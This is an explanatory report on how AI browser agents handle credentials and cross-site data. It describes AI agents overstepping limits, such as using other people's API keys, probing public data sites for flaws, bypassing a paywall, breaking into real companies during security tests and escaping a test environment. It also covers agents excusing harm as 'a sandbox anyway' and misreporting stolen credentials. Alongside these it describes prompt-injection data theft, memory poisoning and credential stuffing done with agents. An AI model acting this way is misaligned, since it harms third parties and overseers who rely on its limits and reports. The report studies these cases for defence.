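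The same-origin policy limits what a web page's code can read from other sites, but a user can still copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another. An AI agent in the browser has some of the same freedom. It may read the balance on the bank's page, keep it in its context, and then type it into a form on a different site. The browser can treat each of these steps as the user's own action. A hostile page's code still can't read the bank's page, but instructions in its text may lead the agent to read it.

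In April 2026, researchers at the University of Washington presented a study of seven browsers with AI features. Four created ways around the same-origin policy, and the researchers carried out a working attack on one, ChatGPT Atlas. They embedded one website inside another, as advertisements often are, and got the agent to pass information from one to the other, as if an advertisement beside someone's inbox could read their email. They also found the right conditions for a similar attack in Chrome with Gemini, the Claude extension and Comet.

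This study and LayerX's overlap on three products, and the companies responded differently to the two reports.

| Product | LayerX | University of Washington |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Attack worked; OpenAI fixed it | Attack worked; OpenAI declined the report |
| Comet | Attack worked; Perplexity closed the report without acting | Conditions for an attack; Perplexity declined the report |
| Claude extension for Chrome | Attack worked; LayerX says Anthropic's patch did not hold | Conditions for an attack; Anthropic did not respond |
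| Chrome with Gemini | Not tested | Conditions for an attack; Google discussed the findings |

LayerX contacted all the companies between October 2025 and January 2026, so it tested versions that are now at least 10 months old. Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied. OpenAI's fix shows that a developer can block a particular trick, though a new trick may need another fix. The University of Washington's result depends more on what a browser lets its agent read than on which model the agent uses, so a better model would help but wouldn't restore the separation between websites.

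Firefox's AI Mode was the safest of the seven, but also the most limited. The researchers saw no clear way to remove the risks without losing what the more powerful browsers can do. David Kohlbrenner, one of the study's senior authors, said that "browser agents aren't ready for the public". Microsoft, which makes a browser, helped pay for the research through gifts.

The same study describes a delayed form of the problem, called memory poisoning. Agents condense what they have read to save space, and some mixed information from different websites. An agent might reject a page's request to post the user's bank number, but if the request enters its memory without a record of its source, the agent might later mistake it for something the user wanted.

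### What Trail of Bits found

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) explains why the loss of separation is serious. The security firm attacked several AI browsers, which it doesn't name because the companies declined to coordinate disclosure. It found that these browsers automatically reuse the user's cookies for requests the agent makes. A hostile page could therefore send the agent to another site where the user was signed in, have it read private data there, and have it send that data out in a further request.

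Trail of Bits compares this to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site along with that site's cookie. Websites defend against it by checking that a request came from their own pages. The same-origin policy also stops the hostile page from reading the reply. An AI agent weakens both protections because it can open the real page, use its buttons and read the reply.

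Such a theft requires that, in one conversation, hostile text and private data both enter the agent's context and the agent can send data out. Blocking any one of these three would stop the theft, but an agent that couldn't read unfamiliar pages, use accounts or send requests would be of little use. Trail of Bits got around restrictions on sending data out, because even a request to an approved website can carry information in its address.

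It also describes the reverse of the usual attack. When a user asked for a summary of a page, the agent followed a link on it and silently signed the user in to an account that the researchers controlled. No password leaked, but the user might then have typed private information into that account. If this happened to the research office on its supplier's website, the next person to save a delivery address or card there could be giving it to a stranger.

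As a remedy, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every website whose content had entered the conversation:

- With no website on the list, the agent could send requests anywhere.
- With one, it could send requests only to that website.
- With two or more, it could send none, since nobody could tell which site had influenced it.

This would have stopped the cross-site thefts, but it would also interfere with ordinary work. If the research office's agent had to collect four articles from four publishers, it couldn't open the second publisher's site after reading a page from the first, unless it fetched each article in a separate conversation.

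The rule also doesn't protect a user from hostile content within a single website. In another test, the researchers sent a malicious direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the latest message, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other conversations. It could have sent them to the attacker through Instagram's chat, and the rule would have allowed this because only one website was involved. Webmail has the same weakness, since anyone can email text to an inbox.

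A more thorough approach is CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that Trail of Bits also recommends exploring. One model plans the work using only the user's request. A second model, which can't take actions, reads the untrusted content. Separate software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks whether the next action may use it. A hostile email could then mislead the second model without changing the plan. The design suits tasks whose steps are known in advance, but when browsing the web, an agent often can't choose its next step until it has seen the page.

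Trail of Bits also notes that many AI browsers are built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and run weeks or months behind its security updates. An attacker who can't trick the agent might still be able to use a web page to exploit an ordinary security flaw in the browser.

### When the password manager is already open

A password manager is a sensible alternative to the office's spreadsheet, but its unlocked session can be misused too. *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) responds to an attack scenario reported by the security firm Zenity. A hostile email, shared document or calendar invitation could influence an AI assistant while the user's 1Password extension was unlocked. The assistant might then be able to open 1Password's website, where the extension would sign it in automatically. It could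 view or edit stored items and change settings, as the user could.

An agent with an open session on 1Password's own website may be able to read the passwords stored in the account. When 1Password instead fills in a password on a login form without showing it to the model, it hides only that password during that login.

Hall and Sen say that the scenario doesn't break 1Password's encryption or bypass its controls, and several limits remain. The extension fills in a password only on websites that match the stored address, so it wouldn't give a bank password to a false login page. It has no command for exporting everything at once. Card and contact details need a confirmation that a web page can't hide. The lack of a bulk export command is the least reassuring of these limits, since an agent can still open items one after another.

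1Password responded by adding a setting that turns off automatic sign-in to its website, and by letting administrators control whether their team members may use it. It also advises users to lock the extension when they leave their computer or browse untrusted pages. A locked extension can't fill in a password for anyone, whatever instructions the agent has read on a page. This protection is built into the software and doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it should hold for current and future models. The drawback for the research office is that an agent working overnight can get passwords from the extension only if somebody has left it unlocked.

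## Do agents use logins that nobody gave them?

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly used credentials they had found themselves, without a hostile web page telling them to. The best-documented cases come from cybersecurity tests in which developers asked the agent to break into something and switched off its usual safeguards. Others come from ordinary research tasks, such as looking up a statistic, and a few come from customers' everyday use. The research tasks matter most for an agent with a credential list, because such an agent mostly fetches information from websites.

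### Borrowed keys to the FBI's crime statistics

The FBI publishes US crime figures through a service that programs can query with an API key, which almost anyone can get. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found agents searching the open web for other people's exposed keys and using them to collect data from the FBI's site. One key came from an obscure code-sharing page on GitHub. The queries suggest that the agents' task was simply to find crime figures.

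The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers investigating these agents, said the agents had got round restrictions on bots and had not hacked a private database. The API keys gave no access to secret information, but services also use such keys to identify who is making a request. The FBI's site would presumably have attributed the agents' queries to the keys' owners, who could have lost access if the agents sent too many.

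DeGraff also linked the agents to tens of thousands of requests for a single campus news page, which were listed on Vanderbilt University's public statistics page. The requests contained the agents' FBI queries and one user's key, so anyone could read the key there.

Nolan describes the agents as "seemingly" OpenAI's, and the company didn't immediately reply to questions. The researchers connected them to agents that had left messages for each other on a German wiki, and OpenAI has confirmed that those agents were its own. The attribution is therefore fairly strong, but it seems to rest on similar behaviour rather than OpenAI's records.

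### What agents try when ordinary research fails

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents did more than use borrowed keys. The researchers, led by Transluce, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI systems, examined records from a public service that scans web addresses for threats. Agents had been using the service to reach pages they couldn't open directly. On 6 March, for example, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested the data in the normal way. When that failed, it tried a service that converts web pages into text, and then packed a small program into a web address.

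In May and June, after normal requests had failed, agents tried to hack three public data providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The researchers saw no sign that any attempt succeeded, though their records were incomplete. They linked the Australian and Data USA attempts to OpenAI's agents through shared targets, tactics and timing. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

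*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including a crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. The requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google test of web research, that asks which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students who reported race-related harassment or bullying. This match is the clearest evidence of what these agents were supposed to be doing. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests OpenAI's involvement but doesn't prove it. The researchers were less sure who was behind similar attempts on Canada's national archive.

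These agents looked for flaws in websites and didn't log in with anyone's password. Anthropic's Claude came closer to that in Georgia. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) broke the story in October. The state charges a fee for a dashboard of vote totals, but an old version of its website issued access tokens to visitors. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude requested one of these tokens without being asked and used it to query the dashboard. Anthropic says that Claude didn't enter the voter registration system or collect any individual's records. Officials saw no foul play, according to Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026).

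The Georgia case involved no leaked password, and a person who came across the old page might also have taken the free data. Published accounts disagree about what Claude was working on. Bot Mutiny quotes a spokesperson describing an internal statistics project, while IT之家's *Anthropic Claude被曝绕过付费墙，调取美国佐治亚州选民数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the spokesperson described a training run. The difference matters because training rewards a model for completing tasks. If Claude was rewarded for getting the figures this way, it became slightly more likely to do something similar again.

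Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, probably covers the Georgia case, though Anthropic didn't name the organisations, partly at their request. The report describes four kinds of unintended action, including working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) lists reused access tokens among the cases. It also notes that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so we know that Claude sometimes does this but not how often.

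### Cybersecurity tests with the safeguards off

Agents took more valuable credentials in cybersecurity tests. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides information on a computer and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. Developers run these exercises without the safeguards in their public products to find out what the model can do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs. On 9 September, it added a fourth incident that its first search had missed. All four happened in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

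| Model | Credentials it took or used | What it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Application and infrastructure credentials of a company that shared a name with the fictional target | A database with several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials that a security company's scanner exposed while running Claude's malicious software | The security company's live database |
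| Internal research model | Access tokens and passwords of an unrelated company | The company's online application and files |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A password from a file on an outsider's computer | Full control of that computer, and one person's personal information |

Mythos 5 searched for credentials throughout its run. It first reached the internet using some it found inside the exercise. It then set out to publish a malicious software package, which required an email address. It treated a phone number as a requirement for getting the address, and tried to pay for the number with credentials for online payment services. That failed, but it found a free email provider and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that check new software, and one of those systems leaked the credentials in the table.

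Anthropic found these cases in its own records, so there is no doubt about who was responsible. When it published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, unlike in the earlier case, where nobody knew about the connection.

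### The Hugging Face break-in

Anthropic began its review because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, the models escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test through a previously unknown software flaw and got into the platform. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in on 21 July.

To see whether Claude would do the same, Anthropic built a simplified imitation of the attack. The model needs a technical flaw to get in, but after that it depends on credentials. It has to obtain an administrator's credentials for an internal system to get onto a computer with internet access. It then has to make the imitation Hugging Face leak a service token (a credential that one program uses to access another) and use the token to read a private dataset.

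None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack in this imitation. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs after researchers deliberately trained it to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in a task to earn a high score instead of doing it properly. METR, an independent evaluator, reached a compatible conclusion in its August 2026 investigation of the real agents. It found that about 700 of them joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test scored them.

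### Everyday use

There is less evidence from customers' own use. BestHub, a website for programmers, describes an accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Someone there was using the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to test a routine database change on a separate copy of the company's system. The agent erased the live database and its backups in nine seconds. BestHub blames an access token with unrestricted permissions and a hosting service that deleted the data without asking for confirmation. The agent's task covered only the test copy, so it had no permission to use the token on the live system, even though the token worked there.

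Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. Its own tests partly support this. In simulated programming and data tasks that a model couldn't complete within its permitted environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 15% and none, respectively. Mythos 5's result shows that the behaviour can occur without an instruction to hack.

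### Why research tasks matter most for a credential list

People in the research office will ask an agent for four articles, which is very similar to asking for crime figures or the number of school counsellors in Georgia. None of them will switch off its safeguards and ask it to attack a computer, so the Hugging Face break-in has little relevance to the office and its spreadsheet, even though it did the most damage to trust in AI agents.

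Suppose the agent collects three articles, but the office's login for the fourth journal doesn't work. The agents that needed FBI data had to search the internet for a key, but the office's agent already has 39 other logins, including a researcher's personal subscription and the login from a public page. It could also open the former colleague's webmail and request a password reset. None of this requires hacking skill, and nothing would look wrong to the journal because the password would be correct. The office would get all four articles and might never ask how the agent got the last one.

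This comparison calls for caution because the agents that Cable and colleagues studied may have been in training or taking a test, where a score depended on the answer. An agent working for a customer can usually reply that it couldn't get the article. But developers train the agents they sell on tasks of this kind, so habits from training may well carry over.

### Pressure to finish the task

Pressure could explain the research cases, because the agents generally tried the normal route first and turned to worse methods only when it failed. An early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 is an especially clear example. It accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer succeed, and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software stopped it from doing so. It tried to give up seven more times while it kept looking for other ways forward, and it found the password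 on the outsider's computer.

An internal research model at Anthropic broke into another company after its target went offline. Researchers reran the model from the point where the target was offline, but told it that it could end the task without penalty if a fault made the task impossible. In every rerun, it gave up within four steps. This suggests that an agent is less likely to misuse a login if its operator has made clear that it can report that it failed.

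### Believing that nothing is real

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems mainly because it mistook them for part of the simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* still gave this explanation after the September report: "the environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it."

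Anthropic had become less sure. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, the company wrote that it should not have used what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The change followed experiments in which researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5, piece by piece, the information the model had received during its run. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran the model from just before it committed to its plan, with stronger evidence that the target was real. It then acknowledged this possibility in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the real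 target only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

So Mythos 5 had the information it needed, and its belief that it was in a simulation looks at least partly like an excuse. Such a belief explains the other cases even less well. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. The agents that used the FBI keys had permission to browse the web. Outsiders can't read what those agents were thinking, but nothing in the published evidence suggests that they thought the FBI's website was fake.

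Web agents could develop a habit of assuming that websites are fake, because many of the sites they see in training are imitations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training runs, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the setting was simulated. Its actions in these flawed tasks included guessing large numbers of passwords and resetting the passwords of other accounts. In one case, it had to buy a ticket and had no card of its own, so it paid with a colleague's card because it was in "a sandbox anyway". It was in fact in a sandbox, but an agent with access to an office's saved card should not use it without permission, even if it believes the shop is fake.

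### Unclear instructions about permission

None of the four exercises told Claude which systems it was allowed to attack. Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable. Researchers interrupted the model to ask whether it had authorisation, and it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted.

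This is the same mistake as treating a working password as permission to use it. The researchers reran Opus 4.7 from points in its attack, adding different information to see what would stop it.

| Information added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 still acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real and had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
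| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Telling the model that it lacked permission made a large difference, but telling it that the company was real made almost none. Most of the actions it still took with the notice on the system only read data. The experiment covers one model in one incident, but the result is encouraging for anyone with a credential list, because a clear rule is easy to write.

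The rule works better when the agent has just read it. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to use only the systems and accounts named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three more steps had passed. If an office puts "use only the journal logins" at the start of a 30-step task, the agent may no longer follow that rule by the time a login fails. It would be safer for the framework to repeat the rule before each login.

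Pressure to finish seems to be the most general of these explanations, since it fits the research tasks as well as the cybersecurity tests. How an agent responds to that pressure depends on what it can access and whether anyone has clearly ruled out using it. A spreadsheet of 40 logins with no record of who agreed to what gives an agent access to many accounts without showing which ones are off limits.

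### How much harm did the agents do?

Anthropic calls the four cybersecurity incidents serious, but says the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact. No one has shown that the research tasks did much damage. The FBI's figures were public, Georgia's totals were for sale to anyone, and the Department of Education saw no effect on its services.

Rijo objects that every finding in the October report comes from Anthropic's investigation of its own products, and that nobody independent has checked the cases or their consequences. Some of those affected also judged the harm differently. In one of the October cases, Claude submitted an invented tip to the Philadelphia police. The police marked it as spam, but Fortune reported in October that they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

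OpenAI has faced criticism for disclosing too little. Nolan reports that outside researchers, not the company, revealed its agents' activity on the German wiki, and that some experts want laws requiring developers to publish such incidents. The researchers could find this activity only because the agents used services with public records. They would not have found an agent that logged in to a journal with someone else's password.

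The harm in the FBI case was also small partly because the exposed key only gave access to public crime data. The security company's exposed credentials, by contrast, gave Mythos 5 access to a live database. There is little sign in these cases that agents held back when a credential was more powerful, so the FBI case offers an operator little reassurance if the next credential on the list opens a bank account.

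### What the developers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. In October it turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring reliably catches this behaviour. According to Rijo, Anthropic says the new tool blocked every case described in the October report. Anthropic has set rules for outside testers who use unreleased models without safeguards. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

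One of Anthropic's monitors, which uses a model to review records after a run, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Separate monitors, which Anthropic built to halt runs in progress, caught the incidents reliably.

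Anthropic is also changing its training to include more tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason, and it rewards the model only for accepting that they can't be done. It had tried a few such tasks in one version of Mythos 5, but released a version trained without them, partly because employees found that version much more usable. The company now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a test of harmful actions during simulated capture-the-flag exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably inflated because the test is designed to provoke bad behaviour.

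Cutting off internet access protects outsiders from Anthropic's tests, but a customer's web agent needs that access to work. Customers depend more on checks such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews each proposed action and can refuse it. Anthropic calculated that this check would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, enough to stop or redirect both models. It would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, possibly because they looked like normal steps in an exercise that the check was instructed to allow. Logging in with a password from the operator's own list would look even more normal.

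## How do criminals use agents with stolen passwords?

Criminals logged in with other people's passwords long before web agents existed. Their usual method is credential stuffing, which means trying leaked username and password pairs on many websites in the hope that people reused them. If someone in the research office joined a gardening forum with the same email address and password they use for a journal, criminals can use a leak from the forum to log into the journal account without attacking the journal itself.

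If a stolen username and password work, the criminal can take over the account. They may then use a saved card, spend loyalty points, send spam in the account holder's name, or sell the login. An email account is especially useful because the criminal can use it to reset passwords on other accounts.

### Why old leaks still open accounts

A leaked password stays useful to criminals until its owner changes it. Push Security, which sells protection for business logins, cites the 2024 attacks on customers of Snowflake, a data storage company. The attackers used passwords that malicious software had been collecting since 2020. They got into the accounts of about 165 organisations and took hundreds of millions of customer records.

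In *Password reuse is rampant*, Radwan and Zejnilovic measured how often people log in with passwords that have already leaked. Their data came from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web and sells protection against bots. The data covered websites on Cloudflare's free plan between September and November 2024. Cloudflare compared passwords, in scrambled form, with a collection of more than 15 billion leaked records. People used a leaked password in 41% of their successful logins. Among all login requests, including those from bots, 52% contained a leaked password, and bots sent 95% of those. Bots trying leaked passwords therefore made up roughly half of all login requests to these sites.

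Cloudflare checked for leaked passwords without matching them to usernames, so its 41% includes someone whose password is "sunshine1" even if that password leaked only from strangers' accounts. The figure doesn't mean that criminals have working logins for two in five people. Cloudflare also treated a login as successful if the website returned the status code 200, which many sites, including standard WordPress sites, also send with a page saying that the password was wrong. This may explain why the study counted 76% of attempts with leaked passwords on WordPress sites as successful.

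### What an agent adds

A short script can try a million pairs of usernames and passwords on one large website without AI. But every website has its own login form, changes it from time to time and tries to keep bots out, so a criminal has to write and maintain a script for each one. Push Security says attackers therefore concentrated on a few valuable sites, even though many of the same passwords would have worked elsewhere. They also needed people to look through the accounts they got into.

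An agent can help with both jobs. It can find the login form on a page it has never seen, as the office's agent does at a new journal. After logging in, it can read the order history or the inbox and judge whether the account contains anything worth stealing.

In early 2025, a week after OpenAI released Operator, an early web agent, Push Security predicted that such agents would spread credential stuffing to many more websites and allow less skilled criminals to do it. In the company's later *5 ways attackers can use Computer-Using Agents to automate identity attacks*, a researcher asked Operator to try a set of compromised logins on five business applications. Operator tried to log in to each one and recorded whether it had worked and why. In another test, it searched a compromised Google Drive for valuable files and described what it had found. That March, The Hacker News (2025) published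 a version of the work that emphasised that Operator needed no custom code for a new site.

The demonstration showed that an agent could do each step, but it covered only five applications, far fewer than the thousands that Push imagined. Operator was slow, got confused by long tasks and had a usage limit. Push acknowledged that a person would do better on any single account. Today's agents are far more capable, so those limits are weak evidence of what is possible now. Whether criminals have found agents worth using depends largely on what the agents cost.

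### From a million leaked pairs to 5,000 accounts

According to CIO Influence, Push checked 5,763 stolen logins that matched its customers' companies and found that only 0.5%, or about 29, still worked. At that rate, a million stolen logins would open 5,000 accounts.

This rate may be too high for an online shop, because most people on a leaked list won't have an account there. Glazier (2026), in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives no exact rate but says that these campaigns try so many logins that even a success rate of a fraction of a percent produces thousands of compromised accounts. Glazier works for Cequence, which sells defences against bots.

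Any of the 5,000 accounts is worth examining if the criminal expects to take more from it than the examination costs. Suppose 500 accounts look promising from the first page, perhaps because they show a saved card, and yield an average of $20 each. The other 4,500 yield an average of 50 cents because most contain nothing useful. These values and the first two costs in the table are assumptions.

| Cost of examining one account | Accounts worth examining | Profit after examination |
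|---|---|---|
| $2 (a person) | 500 | $9,000 |
| $0.10 (a cheap agent) | 5,000 | $11,750 |
| $25 (an expensive agent) | 0 | $0 |

When the cost falls from $2 to 10 cents, the criminal goes through ten times as many accounts but earns less than a third more. This mostly affects people whose accounts weren't previously worth a criminal's time. They may each lose little money, but they still have to recover their accounts.

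The calculation leaves out the cost of trying the passwords. If each attempt cost even one cent, a million attempts would cost $10,000, nearly as much as the accounts are worth. A sensible criminal would therefore use an ordinary script to try the passwords and an agent only for the accounts where one works. Using an agent to try the passwords makes more sense if the list is short or covers many small websites for which nobody has written a script.

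The $25 in the last row comes from a real crime of a different kind. Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, reports that the agents ran on Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models and that the security firm Gambit put the cost at about $25 per target. Those agents scanned targets for weaknesses rather than using stolen passwords, and scanning presumably takes more work than reading someone's order history. Still, we shouldn't assume that an agent's work costs almost nothing.

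### Attacks that investigators have documented

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first well-documented case of agents stealing and testing credentials on a large scale. In September 2025, Anthropic detected that a group had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it confirmed a handful of break-ins.

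People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the use of stolen credentials to move further into a network. Once it had approval, Claude collected credentials from the victim's internal systems, tried them on other systems there and worked out what each credential could open. In one example, it logged in to a database with stolen credentials and spent two to six hours copying and sorting the contents, while the human operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

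This attack resembles credential stuffing, but the credentials came from inside the victims' own networks, not from an old leak. The operators had to check the results from Claude, the agent they used, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. A false claim about a password is easy to catch by trying to log in, but if an agent wrongly reports that an account is worthless, the mistake is harder to catch because nobody is likely to look at the account again.

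Ordinary criminals were using similar methods within a year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the people involved were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. Most of their break-ins began with compromised credentials. They tested what they had collected before using or selling it, and graded some of it by resale value.

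One affiliate broke into a software provider and reached the data of about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of this work. Like session cookies, these tokens work without the password.

When the affiliates found a victim's API key for an AI service, they also used it to run further attacks, in one case for about three weeks. The victim paid for the agents, and the activity appeared under the victim's name. In the worked example, this would reduce the criminal's cost of examining an account to almost nothing, even with an expensive model. Anthropic similarly concludes that lower costs make "previously marginal targets viable".

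Other investigators have found agents collecting credentials quickly. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes a suspected criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then set up a team of agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents fixed technical problems and changed internet addresses without anyone directing them. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the most recent case, from December, in which the theft took 10 days and the victims paid for most of it.

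These cases leave little doubt that criminals use agents to steal credentials and test them inside companies. They are weaker evidence for the scenario Push described, in which an agent works through a list of ordinary people's leaked passwords. Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude, and it chose its most notable cases for the report. Anthropic separately counted 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that total covers every kind of hacking.

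### Who is attacking ordinary customers' accounts?

AI agents do not yet seem to have taken over credential stuffing, judging by what Cequence, a company that protects login pages, has seen. In June 2026, Glazier wrote that attacks by agents were "not yet the primary vector". Most of the harm that Cequence saw still came from ordinary bots that sent their traffic through home internet connections to make it look like real customers' traffic. One beauty retailer received more than 150 million requests a day through the interfaces that programs use, and fewer than 100 came from AI agents using shopping protocols.

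That last figure understates the number of agents because it includes only those that use special shopping protocols. A criminal's agent would have good reason to use the normal login page and look like a person. Legitimate agents may do this too. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes traffic at a telephone company that began the day after a large consumer platform launched an agent. It signed in, passed the second-factor check and reviewed bills while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. Cequence judged it automated but harmless.

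Criminals also disguise their own traffic as that of a legitimate AI agent. During one week in October 2026, a credential stuffing operation made 414,210 visits to an online marketplace under the name of a popular agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page, and every one failed. This was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. Anyone who relied on the visitors' own labels would have blamed the real agent for the attack.

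Security companies' figures can also mislead in other ways. *What the Rest of the Industry Isn't Telling You* (Siefker, 2026), a sales article from Cequence, says the company blocked 3.51 million login attempts in 31 days during an attack by AI agents on a consumer technology brand. But the article describes "real end users" whose AI assistants and home automation software were logging in with valid credentials. Many of these people may have been using unapproved software to reach their own accounts. The logins were unauthorised in the sense that the brand hadn't approved the software, but that doesn't mean the users had stolen the passwords.

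The *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) from HUMAN Security, which sells bot defences, reports an average of 402,000 attempts per organisation in 2025 to compromise accounts after login, and that such attempts had more than quadrupled. The increase shows that account takeover is a growing problem among the websites HUMAN monitors, but not how much of the growth comes from agents.

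A post on the blog withblue.ink describes what an attack by an agent might look like to a victim. In spring 2026, someone got into the email account of the author's mother-in-law, a retired woman who had reused a leaked password and did not use two-factor authentication. The attacker reached more than a dozen of her accounts, mostly within a day, then transferred over 100,000 airline miles, placed orders at shops and posted spam on a neighbourhood network, which banned her for life. The family spent about a week and more than 20 hours recovering the accounts, and never got the miles back.

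The author believes an agent did this, because a human criminal would once have found such accounts worth too little to bother with. This is plausible and fits the worked example, but the post offers no direct evidence, and a few people with good scripts could also have done it in a day. The attacker sent a blackmail email claiming to have put software on the woman's computer. She doesn't own one, which is slight evidence against an agent that read everything carefully.

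### Do commercial agents refuse to help?

A developer could make this crime harder by training its agent to refuse. hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) tested five agents that October on 20 kinds of abuse, such as opening multiple accounts, testing stolen card numbers and impersonating a customer to a support desk. The testers first made each request in plain language. If the agent refused, they reworded the request and then tried simple tricks such as encoding the text.

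| Agent | Cases | Counted as completed | Refused in the end | Needed one or more retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 19 | 16 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Computer Use | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Computer Use | 16 | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| Manus AI | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity Comet | 18 | 15 | 2 | 5 |

In total, hCaptcha counted 81 of 89 cases (91%) as completed. Several agents reset another person's password. Atlas did so after the tester claimed to have that person's approval. In another case, Atlas tried several email addresses and passwords after a login failed. Comet refused to enter an account using someone else's session data, but it agreed to reset an account when the tester pretended to be its owner.

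Some of the tasks hCaptcha counted as completed may be ones the agent was willing to do but couldn't finish. hCaptcha also recorded 16 cases in which an agent failed only because it lacked a necessary feature, and these overlap with the completed ones. Claude, for example, had 18 completions and three missing features in 18 cases. The total also includes tasks that an agent accepted only after a retry. The 91% is better evidence of willingness than of success, and it covers all kinds of abuse, including requests that had nothing to do with stolen logins.

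Some requests were ambiguous. A person who asks an agent to reset a friend's password may be a thief or someone helping a friend who is bad with computers. An agent that refused every such request would also refuse honest users. hCaptcha doesn't report how the agents handled harmless versions of the same tasks.

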